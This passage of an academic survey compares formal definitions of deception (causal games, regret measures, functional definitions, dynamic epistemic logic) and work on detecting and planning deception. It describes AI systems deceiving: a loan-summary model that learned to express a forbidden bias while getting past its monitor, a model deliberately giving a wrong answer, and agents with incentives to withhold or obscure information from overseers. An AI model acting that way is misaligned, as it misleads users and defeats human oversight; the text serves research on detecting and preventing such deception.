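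The definition is deliberately broad. It includes an AI that misleads a human as a side effect of trying to make accurate predictions, and one that denies a human access to information the AI itself lacks. Ward and colleagues think this high standard of truthfulness may be desirable where safety is critical. The drawback is that the definition drops the traditional idea of a deceiver as someone who knows the truth and means to keep it from the target.

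Ward later worked with Tom Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli on a definition that brings belief and intention back in behavioural form. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows:

- **Belief:** an agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.
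- **Intention:** an agent intends to cause an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, it would be willing to use some alternative strategy instead.
- **Deception:** S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes φ and φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

They illustrate it with a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S knows its type, but T does not. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only a weak S. S gets 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

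At equilibrium S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. The alternative for comparison is the honest strategy, in which S defends if strong and retreats if weak. The points for S work out like this:

| | Always defend | Honest strategy |
|---|---|---|
| S is strong | 3 | 3 |
| S is weak | 2 | 1 |
| Average, given T's actual strategy | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Average, if T never attacked | 2.9 | 3.0 |

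Now suppose S is weak and defends.

1. If T were certain not to attack, S would do better with the honest strategy. S therefore intends to cause T's decision not to attack.
2. T does not attack, just as if it had observed that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T believes that S is strong, which is false.
3. S does not believe that it is strong.

All three conditions hold, so S deceives T. But the reason for step 3 is peculiar. By the behavioural test, S would believe it was strong only if it would have acted differently on observing that it was weak, and it defends either way. For the same reason, S does not believe that it is *weak*. It has no belief about its own type, although it can see what its type is. (In the step about S's belief, Sahbane and colleagues write "weak" where the definition calls for "strong". By their test, both versions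 are true.)

T's belief is also unusual. Both types defend, so T learns nothing from seeing S defend, and the probability that S is strong remains 0.9. In epistemic logic, T would consider both types possible and so would have no belief about which one it faced. Here, T counts as believing that S is strong because it acts as if S were strong. It would have acted the same way before S did anything, so S has not given T a new belief. In Chisholm and Feehan's terms, S has caused T to keep a false belief that an honest retreat would have corrected.

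The advantage of this definition is that a program can check it. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that goes through every possible starting situation in a game and determines whether a strategy is deceptive. They used it during training as a "shield", which rejects any deceptive strategy the agent would otherwise adopt. In the war game, the shielded agent learned the best honest strategy, as did an agent trained by an older method that prevents S from influencing T at all.

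The two methods gave different results in another game, where S knows a number and T has to guess it from S's report. S usually gains when T is right, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. Shielding again produced the best honest strategy, while the older method produced nothing useful, because S could gain only by influencing T. Both games are tiny, and Sahbane and colleagues note that checking every situation may be impossible in realistic games and that shielding needs a safe strategy to begin with.

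### Deception as regret

Other researchers measure deception by its effect on the listener. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, use the example of Sam, who is selling a house, and Luca, who has to decide whether to go and see it. Sam knows the facts about the house and chooses what to say. Luca updates the probabilities he assigns to those facts, using his own assumptions about how Sam chooses what to tell him, and then does whatever seems best. Sam's degree of deception is Luca's regret:

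- regret = (what Luca would have got by acting on his earlier beliefs) − (what he gets after talking to Sam)

Sam is deceptive if the regret is positive and "altruistic" if it is negative. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which contradicts this explanation.) What Luca gets can be his practical reward, the accuracy of his beliefs, or a combination of the two.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a visit is worth 4 to Luca if the house suits him and −2 if it does not, and that staying at home is worth 0. The house does not suit him, but at first he thinks there is a 25% chance that it does. A visit is then worth −0.5 on average, so he would stay at home. Sam truthfully mentions the fine bathrooms, and the probability rises to 50%. A visit is now worth 1 on average, so he goes and gets −2. His practical regret is 2. The probability he assigns to the truth has fallen from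 75% to 50%, so his beliefs have also become less accurate.

The two measures can also give different results. If Luca had started at 40%, he would have visited the house anyway. Any encouragement from Sam would then have made Luca's beliefs worse but done him no practical harm.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested which measure fits ordinary judgement by asking 50 people to rate how deceptive the speaker was in three kinds of conversation: a house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist and small talk between coworkers. The table gives the correlation of each measure with their ratings.

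| | Practical regret | Belief regret | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Nutritionist | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In all three settings, harm to the listener's beliefs predicted the ratings better than harm to his interests, which gives some support to belief-based definitions. The combined measure did best, but fitting it to people's ratings by regression gave it an advantage. Even this measure leaves much of people's judgement unexplained, as the low figures for the nutritionist show.

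Regret comes in degrees, and a designer can include it in a learning agent's reward. It also allows for the fact that no speaker can tell a listener everything. But it does not depend on what the speaker believes or intends, so an honest mistake that sends Luca on a wasted trip counts as deception. And because it adds up the effects of a whole conversation, Sam could tell Luca nine useful truths and one harmful lie and still be classified as altruistic.

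### Definitions by effect

Applying the traditional definition to a language model requires claims about its beliefs and intentions, which are hard to establish. One response is to leave the intentions out. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, adopt a "functional" definition derived from the study of animal signals. A signal is deceptive when:

- the receiver forms a belief and acts in a way that actually or potentially benefits the signaller;
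- the action is a rational response to that belief; and
- the belief differs from the signaller's own.

Chen and colleagues say that this definition grounds deception in causal effects and avoids attributing intention to the model. It does avoid intention, but its last condition still refers to what the signaller believes, so doubts about whether language models have beliefs apply to this definition too. The formal definition also allows the receiver's belief to be true, as long as it differs from the signaller's, although Chen and colleagues elsewhere describe deception as inducing *false* beliefs. If Sartre's prisoner benefited from his guards' belief, he would count as a deceiver on the formal definition but not on the informal one.

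Replacing the last condition with "the belief is false" would remove the reference to the signaller's mind altogether. The definition would then cover a great many mistakes. A model that invents a reference may win a user's approval because the reference looks convincing. Chen and colleagues do not want to count this as deception if it happens by accident, so they look for three signs that a falsehood is strategic:

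- The model is more likely to produce it when it brings a benefit.
- It recurs reliably in similar situations.
- It has a measurable effect on what the receiver believes and does.

These signs fill much of the role that intention has in the traditional definition. They also resemble the behavioural test for intention in the war game, since both concern how the agent's behaviour depends on what it stands to gain. A researcher can look for them in experiments without deciding whether the model has a mind.

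They miss the difference between an agent that deceives by habit and one that deceives because of what it expects its target to think. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adapts Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson's scale of animal deception. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then plays in the garden, may whine only because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will believe.

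The dog's whining brings a benefit, recurs reliably and affects its owner, so it shows all three signs. Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether the dog is thinking about its owner's beliefs by observing what it does when the owner is obviously sceptical. If it whines just as much, habit is the more likely explanation.

They apply the same reasoning to a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons or simply acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly, and its summaries alone are not enough to determine which.

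Sarkadi has a more general argument against relying on behaviour. Suppose you hate tea, but drink it every day in front of a friend so that he will think you like it. If he knows only your behaviour, the best explanation is that you like tea. Knowing your intention would change how he interpreted everything he had seen. The argument is convincing for the behaviour he has *observed*, but less so for all the behaviour he *could* observe, because he might find out that you hate tea by watching what you drink when you think you are alone.

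### What a language model believes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended attributing beliefs to any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by doing so. A chess program "believes" that its queen is in danger if treating it as having that belief lets us predict what it will do next. The behavioural definition of belief in causal games is a more exact version of this idea. Researchers using this approach can ask whether a language model deceives people without first settling whether it has an inner life. However, its behaviour must be consistent enough to support attributing one belief rather than another, and Smith and colleagues describe cases where that is in doubt.

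One is role-play, as in a test of honesty called MASK, where a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After a possible breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, but wrote the reply like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture and unwavering gaze. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was guarding anything. When they asked it who was likely to have written prompts like these, it very often named AI researchers. If it took the scene for fiction, then, like someone reciting a Grimm fairy tale, it was not trying to deceive anyone.

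In another test, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question, said that the correct answer would help him build a weapon, and told it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to block his plan. A model that wanted him to believe the wrong answer would probably not have added the explanation, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have wanted to deceive him but been unable to leave the explanation out.

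Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then asked about its identity. Under ordinary questioning, the model kept saying it was Qwen. It stopped only when they presented strong evidence or used prompts designed to override its instructions. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing was almost always enough to make it identify itself as Gemini. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself. If so, its answer was false but honest, although a researcher who knows that the model is Gemini might label it a lie.

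They considered whether Gemini was just following instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did asking it to play less plausible characters. This is the kind of evidence Dennett's approach requires, because the two attributions predict different behaviour, which the experiments can test.

The method is least reliable when a model lies consistently, which is when researchers need it most. They can usually find out what a model believes by asking it in several ways and checking that the answers agree. But a model that is keeping up a lie will give consistent false answers, so they have to infer its belief from what it says in another context. That requires a different prompt, and the Qwen experiment suggests that a prompt can change the belief they are trying to measure.

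## The definitions applied to the same cases

The definitions mostly agree that someone deceives her listener when she gains by telling a lie and he believes it, but they differ on less ordinary cases. In each of the seven below, ¬p is the claim that the target believes or might come to believe.

- The knowing spectator: a fellow magician watches the French Drop. It looks to him as if the coin moves to the right hand, but he knows that it has stayed in the left (p).
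- The misleading truth: Mary's true remark about Valentino's illness leads John to believe that she has not seen him this week, although she went out with him last night (p).
- The silent bystander: a man on a station platform wrongly believes that the last train has gone. A stranger knows that another is coming (p) and does not tell him.
- The disbelieved lie: a tells b that a coin lies tails up. He has seen that it lies heads up (p) and goes on believing it.
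- The honest mistake: in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi wrongly believes that there is no philosophy talk on Friday. She tells Paul so, and he believes her. In fact there is one (p).
- The lucky lie: Sartre's prisoner believes that his comrade Gris is not in the cemetery (p). He tells the guards that Gris is there, which turns out to be true.
- The shadow projector: when a device's motion sensor registers that a room is empty (p), it projects the moving shadow of a person on to the blind. A burglar outside sees the shadow and believes that someone is at home.

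For causal games, the table uses the 2022 definition by Ward and colleagues, which concerns an incentive to deceive. For DLM, it lists the formulas that are true. Two are Icard and Fervari's own, in their simplified form and with the corrected precondition of show−:

- Sim: a believes p, or p is true and she observes it.
- Dis: a observes p and b observes ¬p.

The other two are repaired versions:

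- Dis′: a believes p and b believes ¬p, or a observes p and b observes ¬p.
- Comp: p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p ∧ ⟨α⟩(B̂_b ⊤ ∧ B_b ¬p), where α is the action that a performs. If α is verbal, the formula also requires ¬B_a ¬p.

Comp describes the situation before a acts, while the other three describe the situation at the end of the story. Comp uses show− with both earlier repairs, so a has no arrow from f to e, and f can always happen.

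| Case | Traditional | Causal game | Functional | DLM as printed | DLM repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing spectator | no | no | no | Sim, Dis | Comp, Dis′ |
| Misleading truth | yes | yes | yes | Sim | Dis′, sometimes Comp |
| Silent bystander | no | if silence pays | if silence pays | Sim | Dis′ |
| Disbelieved lie | no | no | no | Sim | neither |
| Honest mistake | no | yes | no | neither | neither |
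| Lucky lie | no | yes | yes | Sim | Dis′ |
| Shadow projector | no | yes | unclear | Sim, Dis | Comp, Dis′ |

Sim is true in six of the seven cases, so it does little to tell them apart.

### The spectator who knows the trick

The fellow magician has no false belief about the coin, so the performer has not deceived him in the traditional sense. His belief also agrees with the performer's, which rules out deception in the functional sense. In a causal game, the target of deception must be someone who would decide differently if he could observe the truth. The fellow magician cannot see the coin in her left hand, but he already knows it is there, so seeing it would not change his decision.

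All four DLM formulas are nevertheless true. Sim and Dis do not mention what b believes. Comp does, but its prediction is wrong. It is true before the pass because show− would leave b believing the coin is in the right hand.

DLM's language can describe b's state of mind as o_b ¬l ∧ B_b l, but the action show− never produces that state, because b always mistakes the fake pass for a real one. The action therefore changes b's beliefs along with his observations, although the observation atoms were meant to keep the two separate.

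The action model show− gives the right result if we redirect b's arrow from e back to e, so that he recognises the fake pass, and change nothing else. At the start of the trick he considers three worlds possible, with the coin in the left hand, the right hand or neither. Action e can happen only if the coin is in the left hand, so afterwards he considers only the actual world possible. He observes the coin in the right hand, believes that he observes it there, and believes that it is in the left.

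The drawback is that the modeller now needs one action model for a naive spectator and another for an expert, although the performer makes the same movement in front of both. Bolander's conditions on arrows, from his work on false-belief tasks, can avoid this. If k means that b knows the trick, b's arrow from e leads to e at worlds where k is true and to f where k is false. One action model then covers both spectators, and the fake pass fools only the naive one.

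### True statements and silence

Mary intends John to believe something false and he does, so she deceives him in the traditional sense. She also deceives him in the functional sense if she benefits from his mistake.

In the causal game, suppose Mary wants John to stay with her and would give the same answer whether or not she had seen Valentino. John thinks she probably has not seen him, so he stays. If she admitted seeing Valentino whenever she had, John would leave on those occasions. If John could observe the truth himself, her answer would make no difference. She therefore has an incentive to deceive him, even though her words are true.

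In DLM, Mary performs tell+ with the content "Valentino has been ill". Comp is true only if John already believed that she would not have seen Valentino if he had been ill. Van Ditmarsch's logic has the same limitation, since honest speech there misleads only a listener who has already ruled out the actual world. Dis′ is true at the end simply because Mary and John disagree about p.

The stranger on the platform did not cause the man's mistake, so he does not deceive the man in the traditional sense. Chisholm and Feehan's broader definitions include allowing someone to remain in error. In the causal game, the result depends on what the stranger would gain, because he has an incentive to influence the man only if some other strategy would be worse for himself. If he gains nothing either way, no strategy is worse than any other, so he has no such incentive. If he wants the last free seat on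 the train, he would lose it by speaking up, so he has an incentive to deceive. The functional definition gives the same two results, since it requires a benefit and *AI Deception* includes "strategic silence" among the signals that can deceive.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, an AI system can deliver or withhold an intelligence report, which it has not read, about whether another country is about to launch a nuclear attack. The human wants to launch only if an attack is coming, while the AI never wants a launch. If an attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the AI delivers it. If an attack is less likely than not, the human would hold back without it, so the AI withholds the report and has an incentive to deceive. At exactly 50%, the AI is indifferent, and the verdict depends on which equilibrium the players have reached.

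Icard and Fervari present Dis as a formula for omission, but it is false in the stranger's case because the man believes, but has not observed, that no train is coming. Dis′ is true, but it would also be true of anyone who knew the timetable.

### Failed lies, honest mistakes and lucky lies

When b has seen that the coin lies heads up and does not believe the lie, he is not wrong about anything. Only Sim is true. Comp is false because tell− would leave b with no accessible worlds. That verdict is right, but the prediction that b's beliefs would become inconsistent is wrong, because they should have stayed as they were.

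Steffi does not deceive Paul in the traditional sense because she did not mean to mislead him. Nor does she in the functional sense, since he ends up believing what she believes. The causal-game verdict is more surprising. Suppose that there is a talk on 60% of Fridays, that Steffi is right about it 90% of the time, and that both of them want Paul to turn up exactly when there is one. At equilibrium she says what she believes and he acts on it. All three conditions for an incentive to deceive then hold:

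1. She influences his decision. If she said "no talk" every week, which would be worse for both of them, he would learn to ignore her and always turn up.
2. She would have no influence if he could see the programme for himself.
3. With the programme, he would decide differently on one Friday in ten.

Steffi is as honest as she can be, yet under Ward and colleagues' definition she has an "incentive to deceive" Paul because she is fallible. They distinguish an honest agent, which accurately signals its beliefs, from a truthful one, which accurately signals the facts, and they base their definition on truthfulness. The later definition by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli excludes Steffi because it requires that the deceiver not believe the false claim.

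DLM treats spoken mistakes differently from visual ones because lying has a precondition about belief and false showing does not. Steffi's statement satisfies none of the four formulas, but the magician who fumbles an honest pass, observing the coin in her left hand without noticing it, satisfies Sim, Dis and Comp.

Sartre's prisoner did not deceive the guards in the traditional sense, but he did in the functional sense, because they released him as a result.

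The causal-game definition concerns the prisoner's strategy. Suppose he would say "the cemetery" wherever he thought Gris was, and the guards would search there, but they would have searched elsewhere if he had answered honestly. He then has an incentive to deceive them even when Gris is in the cemetery. The later definition applies to particular outcomes and requires a false belief, so it excludes that case.

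### A deceiver that may have no beliefs

Presumably the shadow projector neither believes that the room is empty nor intends to mislead anyone. In the traditional sense, its owner uses it to deceive the burglar. The functional definition requires comparing the burglar's belief with the signaller's, so it can't be applied if the signaller has no belief. A modeller could use the sensor reading in place of that belief, and the projector would then count as deceptive.

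The 2022 definition by Ward and colleagues avoids this difficulty. The modeller gives the device a decision about whether to project a shadow and a payoff that depends on whether the burglar stays away. The device then has an incentive to deceive, as long as enough rooms with shadows are really occupied for burglars to treat a shadow as evidence that someone is there.

DLM's observation atoms also suit this case, since o_a p can represent the sensor reading. The device can perform show− if the room is empty and it registers this. It could not perform tell−, which requires B_a p. So DLM can classify what the projector does without requiring it to believe that the room is empty.

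The model nevertheless gives the device beliefs. Every agent in DLM has arrows, and even the one with the fewest beliefs believes all logical truths. Suppose there are two worlds. The room is empty in w and occupied in v, and the sensor registers this correctly in both. The device has arrows from each world to both, so at w it does not believe p. It then performs show−_a(¬p). Action e can happen only at w, and the device's only arrow from e leads back to e. Afterward, the only world accessible to the device is (w, e), so it believes that the room is empty.

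Icard and Fervari write that performing such an action does not change the performer's own beliefs about the facts, but here it does. The precondition of show− doesn't depend on what the deceiver believes, but the update gives her a belief anyway.

### Causation and success

In an action model, the modeller decides how an action affects the target, so show− works whenever a can perform it. Icard and Fervari write that a magician cannot be sure her misdirection will succeed. They express this by noting that B_a φ does not imply [A,e]B_a φ, but that formula is about her own beliefs, not the spectators'. Later they call it reasonable to assume that the French Drop always works, and they leave clumsy magicians to future work.

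Causal accounts instead test whether the act had an effect. When a deceiver keeps someone in error, Chisholm and Feehan ask whether that person would have lost the false belief "but for the act". A causal game makes this test exact. The analyst replaces the signaller's strategy with a worse one and works out what the target would then do.

DLM can express a similar comparison because formulas about different actions can be true at the same world. At the start of the French Drop, ⟨show−_a(r ∧ ¬l)⟩B_b r is true and ⟨show+_a(l ∧ ¬r)⟩B_b r is false. So b will believe the coin is in the right hand if the magician makes the fake pass, but not if she shows him the truth.

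An important difference remains in how the target interprets the signaller's actions. In a causal game, the target's response takes account of the signaller's strategy, so if an AI helps humans whether or not it is aligned with them, its help is no longer evidence of alignment. In DLM, the target's interpretation of an action is fixed, so a spectator who has seen the trick revealed a hundred times will still take the next fake pass for a real one.

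A drawback of the causal test is that it can classify a case as deception when nobody has a false belief. In an example that Ward and colleagues adapt from Paul Christiano, an AI knows whether a diamond is in a vault, and its reward depends only on the accuracy of its prediction. It reports the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. She has to guess, with a 50% chance of being right, although a plain statement would have told her whether the diamond was there. Under the causal test, the AI therefore has an incentive to deceive her about the diamond.

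This is not deception in the traditional sense, because the human is undecided and has no false belief. It is not deception in the functional sense either, because the AI gains nothing from what she does. A theorem in the same paper explains this result. In a two-player game, a signaller with an incentive to signal a fact also has an incentive to deceive the target about it exactly when the signaller's strategy is not truthful. A strategy is truthful if the target always acts as if he had observed the fact himself.

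### Intention and the choice of operator

DLM has no operator for intention, but Icard and Fervari argue that the choice between its two action operators can express it. They take the diamond, ⟨show−⟩φ, to mean that the magician performs the action intentionally. The box, [show−]φ, is also true when the precondition fails. They write that in that case the magician is either not misdirecting the spectators or doing so unintentionally.

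But the diamond adds only the precondition, which for show− means that what a shows is false and that she observes this. That describes her opportunity to mislead someone, not her purpose. When the precondition holds, the box and the diamond are equivalent, as Icard and Fervari note in a smaller example. When it fails, the action cannot happen, so the box does not describe unintentional misdirection either.

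If being able to perform an action meant intending it, people would also have conflicting intentions. At the start of the French Drop, the magician can perform both show−_a(r ∧ ¬l) and show+_a(l ∧ ¬r), so she would intend both to mislead the spectator about the coin and to show him where it is.

A modeller could add Sakama and colleagues' intention operator I_a to DLM and include I_a B_b ¬p in the precondition of show−_a(¬p). A magician could then no longer perform the action by fumbling, and a projector, which has no intentions, could not perform it at all. The modeller would also need a rule for how actions change intentions. Icard and Fervari acknowledge that they assume misdirection is intentional. They suggest that a fuller treatment might draw on a logic of agency, causal games or Sakama's epistemic causal logic.

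### What each approach does best

Observation-based preconditions are most useful when nobody has a good theory of what the deceiver believes. An engineer can check what a sensor registered more easily than whether the device believes it. Observation atoms also distinguish ways of being misled that count as the same under a belief-based definition.

| | b believes ¬p | b believes p |
|---|---|---|
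| b observes ¬p | the fake pass has fooled him | he knows the trick |
| b observes neither | he has believed a lie | nobody has misled him |

Both people in the left-hand column have the same false belief, but one trusted what he saw and the other trusted a speaker. The first might have avoided the mistake with a better view of the stage, while the second needed a more reliable informant. A definition that refers only to belief treats these two people alike. It also treats the two people in the right-hand column alike, although one of them has seen through a trick.

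Belief-based definitions are better at separating what someone tried to do from what happened. The person who told the disbelieved lie tried to deceive b and failed. Steffi did not try to deceive Paul, but he ended up with a false belief. These differences matter for responsibility, since people would blame the liar, although she did no harm, and excuse Steffi unless she was careless. The owner of the shadow projector is responsible for what it does because she is the one who meant to fool burglars.

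Sim is true of the failed liar, but also of someone who knows the truth and says nothing. Under the 2022 causal-game definition, Steffi has an incentive to deceive and the failed liar has none, though most people would judge the reverse. Ward and colleagues support their strict standard by proving that no strategy is better for the target than a truthful one if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision.

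### Checking a deception and planning one

Given a finite model and an action, a program can determine whether a DLM formula is true by building the updated model and inspecting it, as in the worked examples above. This is called model checking. Each of DLM's four types of action at most doubles the number of worlds, so checking a short trick is easy.

Finding a trick is harder. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, combined action models with automated planning. An epistemic planning problem consists of an initial model, a finite set of actions and a goal, which can be a formula about what agents know or believe. A solution is a sequence of actions that can be carried out in order and leads to a model where the goal is true. For the French Drop, the goal could be l ∧ B_b r, and the fake pass alone is a solution. Icard and Fervari suggest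 using DLM this way.

A program can always determine whether a plan exists when there is a single agent, but no program can do so in every case when there are several. Bolander and Andersen prove this by representing a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, as a planning problem. Each world stands for a cell of the machine's tape, and the arrows of two agents alternate to link the cells in a line. Each action carries out one step of the computation, and the goal is true when the machine halts. A program that could determine whether a plan exists for every planning problem could therefore determine whether any machine will halt, which is impossible. A search through longer and longer sequences of actions will eventually find a plan if there is one, but it may never stop if there is none.

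Deception involves at least two agents, so the single-agent result does not help. Simplifying the actions may not help either. In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, Achilleos (2026) settles an open case by proving that planning for two or more agents is undecidable even if actions change no facts and their preconditions contain no belief operator inside another. The proof uses a puzzle in which dominoes have a string of symbols on each half and must be laid in a row so that the top and bottom read the same. Some actions add dominoes to a row represented by the worlds, and others remove matching symbols from its ends. A plan succeeds only if it removes everything.

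Earlier work had shown that planning is decidable when preconditions and postconditions contain no belief operators. DLM's visual actions meet this condition, but its verbal ones don't. The preconditions of show+ and show− contain only basic facts and observation atoms, and their postconditions just make atoms true or false. A practical advantage of observation-based preconditions is therefore that a program can always determine whether some sequence of shows will achieve a goal, even a goal about beliefs.

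The actions tell+ and tell− have belief preconditions and change no facts. If their content is a plain fact, they belong to the class of actions for which Achilleos proves planning undecidable. That class also contains many other kinds of action, so the theorem does not settle whether planning with tell+ and tell− alone is decidable.

A deceiver who plans her own actions needs beliefs even when those actions have no belief preconditions. Bolander and Andersen represent planning from the agent's own point of view, so an action is available to her only if it can be carried out in every world she considers possible. To plan show−_a(r ∧ ¬l), the magician must therefore believe that the coin is in her left hand and that she observes it there. Without this belief, the shadow projector could not plan such an action, although it could still carry one out.

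Their framework also needs changes before it can plan deceptions, because it represents knowledge and requires every world to be accessible from itself. In their version of the Sally–Anne story, Sally does not know where the marble is at the end, instead of wrongly believing that it is in the basket. They expect most of the framework to work for belief as well, but note that a realistic version would need belief revision. In the problem of the reveal, for example, a planner using the printed show+ would treat a spectator with inconsistent beliefs as one who had learned the truth.

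In practice, a planner can stop searching after a fixed time. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses neural networks to guide the search towards promising sequences. Other researchers avoid action models. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) describes a game in which one player has limited attention and assumes that the other is following a particular policy. The other player departs from that policy unnoticed and can then exploit the first player's false beliefs. The method does not yet plan far ahead to create and maintain such beliefs.

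*Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) offers a new way to represent false beliefs but leaves lying agents for future work. Its example is a vote in which some people lie about their preferences to influence the others. The honest voters must act on their beliefs because they cannot know whether anyone has lied to them.

Checks on a causal graph are more limited but easier to complete. The graph has an arrow from one variable to another when the first affects the second, or when a player can observe the first before deciding the second. If every variable has finitely many values and the players do not randomise, a program can try every combination of strategies, find the equilibria and test each equilibrium for an incentive to deceive. The number of combinations grows very quickly, and the modeller must supply probabilities and payoffs, which DLM does not need.

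Ward and colleagues prove a result that needs only the graph, without any numbers. If the graph has an arrow from a fact to each of the target's decisions, nobody has an incentive to signal that fact to him, and therefore nobody has an incentive to deceive him about it. A designer worried about deception can therefore look for facts that the overseer cannot observe, and remove the incentive by letting her observe them directly.
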